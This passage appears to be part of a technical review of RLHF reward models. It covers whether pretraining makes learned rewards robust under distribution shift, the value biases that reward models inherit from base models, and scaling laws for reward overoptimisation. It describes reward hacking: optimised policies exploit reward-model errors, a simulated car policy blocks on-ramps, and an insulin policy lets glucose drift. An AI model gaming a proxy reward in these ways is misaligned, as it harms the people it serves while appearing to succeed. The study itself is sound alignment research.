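The argument for pretraining is that a pretrained reward model should be right more often on unfamiliar inputs. Labels determine the reward only for the kinds of input they cover. On other inputs, the network's predictions depend on the weights it had before it was trained on any labels. Random weights make those predictions arbitrary, while pretrained weights reflect at least some facts about the world.

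Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, proved that starting weights have this role in logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum of features through the logistic function. Fitting a reward to human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model is the same calculation if the features are fixed and each input is the difference between the features of two behaviours. Suppose the training inputs vary only in some directions, which together make up a space W. Gradient descent then ends at

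w_final = w_data + (the part of w_start at right angles to W)

The first term depends only on the data. The second is whatever the starting weights happened to be, and training doesn't change it at all. This is because each training step moves the weights only along directions that occur in the data, so the weight on a feature that never varies stays where it was. (The theorem also requires the loss to have a minimum, which it does if people's choices are noisy enough that no set of weights predicts them all.)

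Suppose a car's reward depends on two features, how jerky the ride is and how fast the car goes on ice, and all the clips being compared come from summer. After 5,000 comparisons, the weight on jerkiness has settled at −2. The weight on icy speed is still at its starting value because no clip shows ice, and another 100,000 summer comparisons would not change it. If that starting value was +0.5, the car earns more reward the faster it drives on ice, whereas if it was −1, the car slows down.

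Self-supervised pretraining can supply better features, though it can't supply the −1 directly because it involves no preferences. A pretrained encoder might represent an icy road as slippery, like the wet roads in the summer clips, and the reward model would then apply to ice what it learned from rain. The argument therefore also assumes that pretraining places unfamiliar inputs close to familiar ones that people would judge the same way. If the encoder grouped ice with pale concrete because they look alike, the reward would be wrong about ice however much data the encoder had trained on.

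### Night photographs and indoor cats

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika reported in 2019 that pretraining can improve robustness, and Hendrycks and colleagues reported the same in 2020 for pretrained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues later found that the benefit depends on how the new inputs differ from the training data.

They illustrate this with a classifier that has to tell cats from dogs. If all the training photographs show daylight scenes and the test photographs show night scenes, a network trained from scratch may have learned features that only work in good light. A pretrained network can start from features that don't depend on lighting, so it has a better chance of extrapolating to the night scenes.

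Suppose instead that 90% of the cats in the training photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, and that the test reverses these proportions. Every combination of animal and setting occurs in the training data, so the test requires no extrapolation. The classifier fails because it learned to rely partly on the background, which predicted the animal well during training. By the theorem, the model's predictions on such inputs depend only on the training data, so a different starting point won't help.

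Reward models can pick up the same kind of bias. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate of two answers, and in 90% of the labelled pairs the accurate answer is also the longer one. The reward model can measure length perfectly, but its features identify the more accurate answer only 80% of the time, with errors that are independent of length. When the two clues conflict, length is the stronger evidence (odds of 9 to 1 against 4 to 1), so a well-fitted model follows length and predicts 90% of choices correctly. On pairs where the accurate answer is the shorter one 90% of the time, the same model would predict only 10% correctly, and training it on more labels of the original kind would not help.

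Better pretraining might, however, if it raised the 80% to 95%. Accuracy would then become the stronger clue, at 19 to 1, and the model would predict 95% of choices both before and after the shift. The theorem doesn't allow for this because it holds the features fixed. Cohen-Wang and colleagues discuss a related argument from language research that when pretrained models cope better with misleading correlations, it is because they learn more from the few counterexamples in the data. They regard this as another form of extrapolation. Either way, "pretraining doesn't fix bias" is only a rule of thumb for reward models.

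The experiments behind the rule used image classifiers. A pretrained classifier is often more accurate on every kind of image, so high accuracy on shifted images doesn't show that it is robust. The researchers therefore trained models from scratch and plotted their accuracy on the shifted images against their accuracy on the original ones, which gave nearly a straight line. A pretrained model's effective robustness is how far it lies above this line.

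Researchers tested 55 pretrained models on two variants of ImageNet, using 78 models trained from scratch as the baseline. Some of the pretrained models were much more robust than the baseline on a set of sketches. On a second set, of photographs that closely resemble the original ones, the best pretrained model was only 1.8 percentage points above the baseline, even though the largest had a billion parameters and had trained on two billion captioned images.

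The researchers also built artificial shifts. In one, a colour tint matched the correct label during training but not in the test, and pretraining gave almost no protection. Pretraining helped substantially when the test images were upside down or had a random tint that never appeared in training. The researchers then divided natural test sets into images that could have come from the training set and images that couldn't. On sketches and artistic renditions, pretraining helped much more with the second group. On the set of similar photographs, it helped with neither group, possibly because those images were harder but not really unfamiliar.

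In one test on satellite images, pretraining and correcting a bias in the training data complemented each other. The classifier had to handle images from later years and from regions that were rare in its training data. Pretraining fixed some of the errors, and retraining the last layer on data balanced by region fixed mostly different ones. Using both methods fixed most of the errors that either fixed alone.

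The most useful experiment for RLHF tested classifiers that predict hair colour. In a large collection of portraits, 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so the classifiers learn to use gender as a clue and do badly on blond men. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on the whole collection barely reduced the problem. The researchers then edited some portraits to change only the hair, so that each person in them appeared both blond and not blond. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on 64 of these images made it accurate and much more robust, although all 64 showed women. Models trained from scratch on the edited images were also robust, but needed many more of them to become comparably accurate.

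Cohen-Wang and colleagues did not test reward models, but if their finding carries over, a small set of carefully matched pairs could help more than a large set of ordinary ones. The two answers in a pair might have the same length and style and differ only in accuracy. Pretraining would let the reward model apply what it learned from these pairs to other subjects. But developers have to know about a correlation before they can choose pairs that break it, and a reward depends on many more things than hair colour does.

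### Asking about the rare cases

Kaufmann and colleagues instead argue that synthesised queries improve robustness because they can cover rare cases and fill gaps in the system's information about people's preferences. In terms of the theorem, this adds directions to W, so less depends on the starting weights. They cite general research on active learning, which compares generated queries with queries chosen from existing data, but no experiment on the robustness of a learned reward. ReQueST remains the clearest example, since its agent learned to avoid a trap through queries about places it had never reached.

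Suppose one recorded clip in 10,000 shows a child running into the road. If people compare 500 random pairs, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 clips shows this. A world model could generate fifty such clips, but a company with a million recordings already has about 100 and could find them with an ordinary search. Generating clips is essential only for events that nobody has recorded, and the world model is itself extrapolating when it generates those.

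Synthesised queries could also correct a bias, which a pretrained encoder may be unable to do. If passengers are usually uncomfortable when the car brakes hard, a world model that includes the cabin could separate discomfort from hard braking by generating clips of hard braking with a relaxed passenger and gentle driving with a queasy one.

The two arguments imply different results for night driving. If the argument from representations is right, a pretrained reward model should do better on night clips even without labels for them. Synthesised queries help only once people have answered some about night driving, but they could help a reward model that started from random weights.

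### Reward models with their own pretraining

For language models, researchers have also added a pretraining stage for the reward model itself. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic introduced preference-model pretraining, which trains the reward model on votes and edits from public websites before fine-tuning it on the target preference labels. The Qwen group scaled this up in *WorldPM* (2025), training models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million preferences from public forums.

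Reward models became steadily better at recognising deceptive features in answers as data and model size grew. Detecting these features is a form of robustness, so this result supports the claim. On questions of objective knowledge, only the larger models improved. There was no such trend on subjective preferences, which came from a limited number of people or from an AI. This suggests that more forum votes don't help a reward model predict what a particular group of people likes, perhaps because votes average over all the forum's readers.

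*WorldPM* also tested this stage as a starting point for further training on smaller sets of 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 human preferences. It improved generalisation broadly, by more than 5% on many of the key subtasks. As with Askell and colleagues' method, the gain comes from extra human judgments, not from self-supervised pretraining. If voters favour confident answers regardless of accuracy, training on 15 million votes will also teach the model that preference thoroughly.

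Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without human votes in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*. Their method, POLAR, starts from the formula behind DPO, in which any target policy defines a reward. If a network could judge whether two answers came from the same policy, it might serve as a general reward model when given an example of the desired behaviour for comparison.

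POLAR's pretraining needs only text and a collection of language models:

1. Take the opening of a passage from an ordinary pretraining corpus, between 1 and 1,024 tokens long (tokens are words or pieces of words).
2. Pick two language models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 checkpoints from the training of a single model.
3. Have the first model write two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the second write one, B.
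4. Train the reward model to give A₂ a higher score than B when A₁ is the reference.

The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with the choice made automatically:

−log σ(r(A₁, A₂) − r(A₁, B))

Here σ is the logistic function, and r also takes the opening of the passage as input. The larger of the two POLAR models has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text.

The first stage of POLAR's training teaches the reward model to recognise which policy wrote a text, without showing it which policy people prefer. In the second stage, annotators rank three answers to each of 150,000 prompts. The best answer becomes the reference, and the model learns to score the second-best above the worst. During reinforcement learning, POLAR scores each new answer against a reference answer from a strong model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1.

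Dou and colleagues used POLAR and several existing reward models to train four policies with PPO. The table gives average scores on 20 benchmarks, which range from open-ended chat to mathematics.

| Policy | Before RLHF | Skywork 27B | WorldPM 72B | POLAR 7B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 58.3 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 49.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
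| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

POLAR did best every time, with a tenth as many parameters as WorldPM. But it had a reference answer for every prompt, often from a model stronger than the policy. The researchers gave the same references to the other reward models, which had not learned to use them and did better without them.

### What POLAR's pretraining contributed

Dou and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of the references from that of pretraining. They trained reward models on the same human rankings, with and without each, and used those reward models to train InternLM3 8B. Preference accuracy is how often a reward model picked the higher-ranked answer.

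| Reward model | Size | Preference accuracy | Policy score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No references, no POLAR pretraining | 1.8B | 63.3% | 57.60 |
| References only | 1.8B | 72.6% | 59.45 |
| References and POLAR pretraining | 1.8B | 74.0% | 62.60 |
| No references, no POLAR pretraining | 7B | 70.8% | 59.73 |
| References only | 7B | 76.5% | 60.76 |
| References and POLAR pretraining | 7B | 76.3% | 63.18 |

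Pretraining raised the policy's score by 3.15 points with the smaller reward model and by 2.42 with the larger, more than adding the references did. Preference accuracy hardly changed. It rose by 1.4 points in one case and fell by 0.2 in the other, and the standard error of such a difference is about 1 point even with 3,000 test questions.

According to the abstract, POLAR raises preference accuracy from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and engineering questions, and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing, compared with the best existing reward models. In the ablation, the 7-billion-parameter model without POLAR pretraining reached 77.4% and 86.8% on the same tasks. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from having a reference answer rather than from pretraining.

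Dou and colleagues respond that preference accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model trains a policy, as Razin and colleagues also found. This is a fair point, and the higher policy scores are real evidence that the pretraining helped, but it isn't clear that they show robustness. A robust reward model should keep predicting human choices on unfamiliar inputs, and the pretraining left prediction accuracy almost unchanged. Pretraining may instead have helped in another way, for instance by spreading out the reward model's scores so that the policy learned faster.

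The gain was also uneven. With the smaller reward model, pretraining added 7.1 points on open-ended general tasks and 4.7 on following instructions, but only 1.0 to 1.6 on coding, reasoning, mathematics and knowledge. Automated graders score open-ended answers on several of those benchmarks, so part of the gain may reflect a style that such graders score highly. Copying the reference answers doesn't by itself explain the gain, because fine-tuning InternLM3 directly on them left its average at 56.4.

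Before training on any human rankings, the smaller POLAR model predicted 66.3% of preferences correctly, where guessing would give 50%. An OpenAI embedding model, used only to measure how similar each answer was to the reference, reached 65.5%. The reference was the best answer, so similarity to it was already a useful clue. POLAR's score is therefore weak evidence that learning to tell policies apart teaches a model about quality.

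All of these reward models started from InternLM2.5, a language model already trained on trillions of tokens. The ablation therefore measures the value of an extra pretraining stage and doesn't compare a pretrained reward model with one trained from scratch. The extra stage took about 175 hours on 912 GPUs for the larger model, compared with half an hour on 16 GPUs for the training on human rankings. Dou and colleagues didn't test whether spending the same money on more rankings would have worked as well.

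### The same answer in different words

Rewording is a simple kind of shift, since a person's opinion of an answer should stay the same if its meaning does. Dou and colleagues give an example in which POLAR scores answers about how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". An answer identical to the reference scored 0.7, a correct paraphrase scored −1.3, and a correct answer that first spelled out the word and counted the letters scored −6.5. All the answers with the wrong number scored below −9.5.

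The reward model ranked these correct answers above the wrong ones, but it penalised the careful answer by more than seven points for showing its counting, which the reference didn't do but many people would like to see. In a second example, the task was to summarise the novel *Dune* in one witty sentence. A near-copy of the reference with false details scored −7.7, and an apt but quite different summary scored −6.9, only 0.8 points higher. The researchers chose both examples themselves, so the examples show how the scores behave but not how often they go wrong.

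Changing the text around an answer can also affect how accurately a reward model judges it. Dou and colleagues gave existing reward models a reference answer in the prompt, in a format those models had not trained on. The answers to be judged stayed the same, but the average accuracy of Skywork 27B fell from 72.4% to 70.6%, and its accuracy on multilingual questions fell from 76.9% to 60.0%. Its accuracy rose on some categories, including coding. People would hardly judge an answer in another language worse for having a good one to compare it with, so the drop looks like a failure of robustness to format. All these models began from pretrained language models, and that did not prevent the drop.

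### What else the reward model inherits

If pretraining determines the reward where labels are missing, it will do so even on questions where we have no reason to trust it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* examined ten leading reward models, some built on Google's Gemma and others on Meta's Llama. The researchers recorded how each model scored many possible answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In earlier work, they had noticed that one developer's Gemma-based reward model scored versions of "Love" highest, while the same developer's Llama-based model scored "Freedom" highest, although both were trained on the same preference data.

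To measure such differences, they used a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. Agency words concern individual goals, such as "success" and "ability", and communion words concern relationships, such as "friends" and "family". Across 27 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The ten highest-scoring words included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

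The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the rankings followed two bell curves, the curves would overlap substantially, and a random ranking from the higher curve would beat one from the lower curve about 61% of the time.

A reward model might favour certain words regardless of the question. To check for this, the researchers also asked for the worst thing ever in 27 ways, and the pattern reversed, as it should if the scores reflect values. The models also differed on words for moral concerns. Llama-based models ranked authority and fairness higher, while Gemma-based models ranked care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But only the words for care clearly reversed when the question changed from best to worst, and those for authority, loyalty and sanctity kept the same order. At least part of this difference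 may therefore reflect a preference for the words themselves.

The split between agency and communion existed before any reward training. The researchers compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to 82 nouns, and found the same pattern in the instruction-tuned and base versions. They then treated the difference between two language models as a reward, using the formula behind DPO, and gave more weight to words that at least one of the models was likely to use. In all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, Llama leaned towards "Freedom" and Gemma towards "Love". The gap generally grew with model size.

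### How many labels it takes to overcome the base model

The researchers next trained their own reward models on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using the same preference data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 steps (64,000 comparisons), and then stayed about the same. In separate runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, more data reduced the final gap, but mitigating it took about 100,000 comparisons. Changing the source of the data made little difference.

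A third base model, Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more strongly than Gemma did. Its preference did not weaken during training, and it still differed from Llama at the largest amount of data. The figure of 100,000 comparisons therefore comes from one pair of base models and one pair of values, and can't be used as a general rule.

The theorem of Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggests a reason. Ordinary preference data consists of answers to practical requests, and few of the pairs involve a choice between freedom and love. If the comparisons hardly vary in that direction, training hardly changes the model in that direction, and most of what it inherited from the base model remains. A few hundred pairs that set these values against each other might then change the model's preference between them more than another 100,000 ordinary pairs would, but the researchers did not test this.

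Their training method could also explain some of the persistence. They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how far the weights can change. Training all the weights might have erased more of the base model's leanings.

In 2024, a group led by Rui Yang developed Generalizable Reward Models (GRMs), which keep the base model's ability to generate text while they learn to predict preferences. This is meant to preserve the pretrained features so that the reward generalises better. GRMs built on Gemma and Llama still showed a large gap between agency and communion after more than 630,000 comparisons. The researchers who reported this gap warn that they can't yet attribute it to the GRM method, because they didn't run a controlled test. But that explanation would make sense, since the method can't preserve only the useful pretrained features.

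The researchers acknowledge limits to these findings. They mostly tested one-word answers, which people seldom ask a language model for. Earlier work that searched for high-scoring answers of up to about nine tokens found similar patterns, but a normal reply is much longer. The reward models the researchers trained had only 2 or 3 billion parameters, although the ten public ones had up to 27 billion. They also tracked only two dimensions of value through training, and a reward model may need more data to lose its inherited leanings on many dimensions at once.

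The study also has no human answer to compare the reward models with, because it didn't ask anyone whether freedom or love is the greater thing. People disagree about that question, so neither model is simply wrong. But two reward models trained on the same human choices should generalize from those choices in the same way. Where they differ, at least part of the reward comes from the base model rather than from the people whose preferences it is supposed to represent.

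### Collecting labels after the shift

None of these studies measures whether pretraining helps a learned reward stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured distribution shifts carefully but used image classifiers, while the POLAR experiments didn't separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. To test the claim, researchers would need human labels collected after the shift and reward models that differ only in their pretraining.

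With a simulated car or robot, researchers could compare random starting weights with an encoder pretrained on unlabelled recordings. Starting from random weights wouldn't work for language models, so there they could train several base models of the same size and design on different text, and add a pretraining stage like POLAR's to some of them. All these reward models would train on the same 10,000 comparisons. In the car or robot experiment, one more group would start from random weights, but synthesised queries about rare cases would replace 1,000 of its comparisons. This would test Kaufmann and colleagues' argument separately from the argument about representations.

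The researchers should then collect new human choices on three sets of pairs. One would resemble the training data. Another would contain something new, such as night driving or questions in a language that the labels didn't cover. The third would contain familiar inputs but reverse a correlation, so that the shorter answer is usually the better one. Each set would need about 4,000 pairs to detect a difference of 2 percentage points between two reward models. At least two people should judge each pair, because a reward model can't be expected to predict choices on which people disagree.

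Cohen-Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy after the shift against accuracy before it. Doing the same for reward models would avoid mistaking a model that is better at everything for a more robust one. If their rule holds for rewards, the pretrained models will lie above the line fitted to models trained from scratch when the shift is to the night clips or the new language, but on that line when the correlation is reversed. If they lie above it in both cases, pretraining has probably made the features people care about easier to detect.

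A fourth set could contain questions of value on which the base models differ. Since no single answer is correct, researchers should compare each reward model's predictions with the range of answers that people give. If the labels are effective, adding more of them should move reward models with different pretraining towards that range. If each reward model instead stays close to its own base model, the people who supplied the labels have had little influence on that part of the reward.

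## Whether the learned reward withstands optimisation

Optimisation favours inputs that a reward model overrates, even if they are very rare. Suppose a reward model ranks answers correctly except for one in 1,000, which is confident nonsense that it scores above everything else. A test on a few hundred random answers would probably miss this. But if a system samples 1,000 answers and returns the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling), it will return nonsense 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning has a similar effect, because each update makes high-scoring answers more likely, regardless of why they score highly.

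### The curves of 2022

Tracking true quality during optimisation takes a very large number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by replacing people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they treated as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. When they optimised a language model against each proxy, the gold score rose at first and later fell.

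Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. The gain in true reward closely followed

best-of-n sampling: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The constant a sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and b sets how soon it starts to fall. Both depend on the proxy and the method.

Gao and colleagues modelled the gain in true reward from best-of-n sampling as d(a − bd), where a and b are fitted constants and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 samples. With more samples the chosen answers get worse, and at d = 4, or about 24 million samples, the gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula to data with up to 1,000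 samples, and it correctly predicted the results with up to 60,000.

Larger reward models withstood optimisation better. In reinforcement learning, the coefficient a was about the same for every size, while b fell steadily as size increased, so the peak came later and was higher. More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

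Gao and colleagues' results don't show the effect of pretraining, because every proxy reward model started from a pretrained GPT-3 model. Comparing model sizes doesn't isolate the effect either, since larger GPT-3 models have more parameters as well as better features. Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust, whatever their size and amount of data, and found weak evidence for this. If this also holds for pretraining, then pretraining protects against overoptimisation only to the extent that it makes the reward model more accurate on ordinary answers.

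### Tests since then

The reinforcement learning curve also describes methods without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to the win rates of policies trained with DPO and similar methods, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and studied the effect of the number of comparisons, M, which Gao and colleagues had not fitted as neatly. They found that the highest true reward a proxy can deliver grows roughly as √(log M). For their smallest proxy, log M fitted almost equally well, but the results clearly ruled out growth in proportion to M or √M.

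If the peak is proportional to √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, it grows very slowly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. This also limits how much pretraining can help by reducing the number of labels needed. If a better representation made each comparison as informative as ten, 10,000 comparisons would act like 100,000, and the peak would rise by about 12%.

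However, the theory behind this law assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so knowing that people like one answer doesn't help predict whether they'll like another. A pretrained representation is useful because similar answers tend to have similar rewards. The experiments don't depend on this independence assumption, but all their proxies came from one family of pretrained models, Qwen3, so we can't tell from them whether different pretraining would change the curve.

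In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) cast doubt on accuracy as a measure of robustness. They trained language models to judge short stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train other models to write. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on a fixed set of stories than judges that answered immediately. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, a 32-billion-parameter gold model rated the writing models higher when they were trained with judges that answered immediately. With one reasoning judge, the writing model's Elo rating rose to 803 and then fell to 501.

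The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so reasoning itself may not explain the difference between them. The ranking also depends on a single gold model, and a smaller check with another judge was inconclusive. Still, the result agrees with what Razin and colleagues found for ordinary reward models, and it casts doubt on the idea that equal accuracy means equal robustness.

### The reference policy as a restraint

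Pretraining could improve these curves by leaving fewer errors in the reward model for the policy to exploit. It could also help through the reference policy, even if the reward model is no better. A pretrained reference policy mostly produces ordinary text, and the KL penalty keeps the policy being trained close to that reference.

The strength of this restraint depends on β, the weight of the KL penalty. In the exact solution to the KL-regularised objective, an answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is its reward. An answer that was a million times rarer than another therefore becomes equally likely only if its reward is higher by β · log(1,000,000), or about 13.8β. With β = 1 this is 13.8 points, and few errors in a reward model are that large. With β = 0.1, which Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, it is only 1.4 points.

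The KL penalty depends only on how rare an answer is under the reference policy, so it discourages excellent rare answers as much as rare nonsense. It also does little to prevent common faults. If the reference policy writes a long-winded answer 5% of the time and a concise one 95% of the time, an extra reward of 2.9β for the long-winded answer, where β is the penalty's coefficient, is enough to make the two equally likely.

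In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. Policies with the same KL divergence had the same true reward whether or not training had included a penalty, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. A stronger starting policy didn't reduce overoptimisation either. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher true reward than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and true reward was almost the same.

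Restarting from the reference policy may help more if people keep supplying new labels. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) used a gold model to simulate several rounds of data collection and training. Overoptimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement levelled off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the reference policy was the most robust option, but it left less room for optimisation.

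### Rare answers with enormous scores

Restraining KL divergence from the reference policy can fail completely if some errors in the learned reward are large enough. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the learned reward as the true reward plus an error, and study how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy earns an arbitrarily high average learned reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

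Suppose the probability that an answer from the reference policy scores above x is 1/x³. The probability of a score above a million is then 10⁻¹⁸. A new policy could copy the reference policy except for one time in 100,000, when it writes an answer that scores above a million. Its average reward would rise by at least 10 points, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.0003. People would get almost exactly the answers they got before training, so if the high scores are errors, the added reward would not reflect better answers. With an exponential tail, where the probability is e⁻ˣ, the same change would produce a KL divergence of about 10.

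Kwa and colleagues also proved that the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that the true reward has no upper limit and the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward. But they doubt that the errors of real reward models are independent of true quality. For example, if a reward model overrates long answers, its errors depend on length, which also affects quality.

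They then examined two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, although the larger model's scores on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. A policy that wrote the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 points of reward. These results are reassuring about those two models, but both started from pretrained networks, so the test doesn't show whether pretraining made their tails lighter.

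Developers can also prevent the problem by capping the reward or changing the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that limiting Rényi divergence, a different measure of how far a policy has moved, rules out unbounded gains for a broad class of reward distributions.

### A reward that is right only near the reference policy

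A reward can be overoptimised even if its errors are small. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. In one of their simulations, self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, and the aim is to shorten everyone's journey. When the cars drive like people, higher average speed correlates with shorter journeys, so average speed looks like a good reward. A policy trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic fast but left the cars on the ramps waiting indefinitely.

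Let r be the correlation between the two rewards under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

gain in true reward ≥ (gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)) / r

Both gains are in standard deviations. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. It is the average of π/π_ref − 1 over the new policy's behaviour. If r = 0.9, χ² = 1 and the proxy reward rises by 1, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63. With the same r, if χ² = 25 and the proxy reward rises by 2, the bound is negative, so the true reward could fall.

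This bound connects the two ways pretraining could help. If a pretrained reward model raised r from 0.6 to 0.9, the policy could reach a χ² about 3.4 times as large before losing the guarantee for a given proxy gain. But r measures the correlation between learned and true reward only on the reference policy's behaviour, so two reward models with an r of 0.9 could make very different errors once the policy has moved away from the reference.

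The researchers also propose penalising χ² instead of KL divergence. If the new policy writes an answer a million times as often as the reference policy, that answer counts as 13.8 in the average that defines KL divergence but as about a million in the one that defines χ². In their language model experiment, the starting policy had a true reward of 16.37, again as measured by a larger reward model. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and with a χ² penalty to 16.94. The difference between the two penalties was well within the variation between runs. Both prevented the drop in true reward, but the gain over the starting policy was small.

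For machines, penalising departures from the reference policy's actions may not be enough. In a simulation of insulin treatment, the proxy reward put too much weight on saving money. A policy could give slightly less insulin at each step, staying close to the reference policy's actions, while the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. With the usual KL penalty on actions, the trained policy did no better than the reference policy. It improved substantially when the researchers instead penalised changes in the states it reached. Kaufmann and colleagues' claims concern machines of this kind, where small differences in action add up over time.

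### Five pretrainings and twenty-five reward models

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) provides the nearest controlled evidence on whether pretraining affects exploitable errors. At each of three sizes, the team pretrained a T5 language model from scratch five times, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text drawn from the same collection. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per size and task.

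The 25 reward models were nearly indistinguishable on ordinary test pairs but diverged under optimisation. On the summary test pairs, the largest models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. When one reward model picked the best of several answers, models with the same pretraining also tended to score that answer highly, while those with different pretraining scored it significantly lower. When choosing the best of 16 answers, two reward models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time. Using larger models did not close this gap, and reinforcement learning widened it.

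Even the random seed used in pretraining affects which answers a reward model overrates, and the preference labels don't correct this. Equally accurate reward models can therefore make different errors. The experiment doesn't show whether better pretraining leads to fewer exploitable errors, because the five runs weren't designed to differ in quality.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the differences to build ensembles, which combine the scores of five reward models. If one model overrates an answer and the others don't, the combined score should stay reasonable. The table shows how often a larger reward model, with about 11 billion parameters, preferred the chosen summary to the starting policy's summary. This larger model stood in for human judges.

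| Scores from | Win rate |
|---|---:|
| A single reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

During reinforcement learning, the true reward fell most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members were pretrained differently. The type of ensemble made little difference for summaries judged only on factual accuracy.

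The ensembles failed on errors that every reward model shared. About half the answers from an assistant trained to be helpful were lists, compared with roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the source, whereas policies trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which left less to get wrong. All five pretraining runs used the same text collection, so pretraining on different text might have made the reward models more diverse, but the experiment didn't test this.

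### Averaging weights

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute because every answer needs several scores. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (2024) reduces the compute needed by building the reward models on one shared network. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) go further and average the weights of several fine-tuned reward models into a single network. They report that a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model 79.4% of the time.

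*WARM* averages the weights of reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It relies on the observation that such models are linearly mode connected, meaning that networks on the straight line between their weights also perform well. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one. Pretraining therefore makes this defence against overoptimisation possible, whether or not it improves the reward model directly. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026) uses the same property to average a fine-tuned reward model with the pretrained model it came from.

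But shared pretraining limits how much error averaging can remove. Suppose that half the variance of each reward model's error comes from pretraining and half from fine-tuning, and that averaging weights works roughly like averaging scores. Averaging five models with the same pretraining then reduces the error variance from 1 to 0.6, and adding more models could not bring it below 0.5. Five models with fully independent pretraining would reach 0.2, but a developer couldn't simply average their weights and would have to run all five.

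### Curves at equal accuracy

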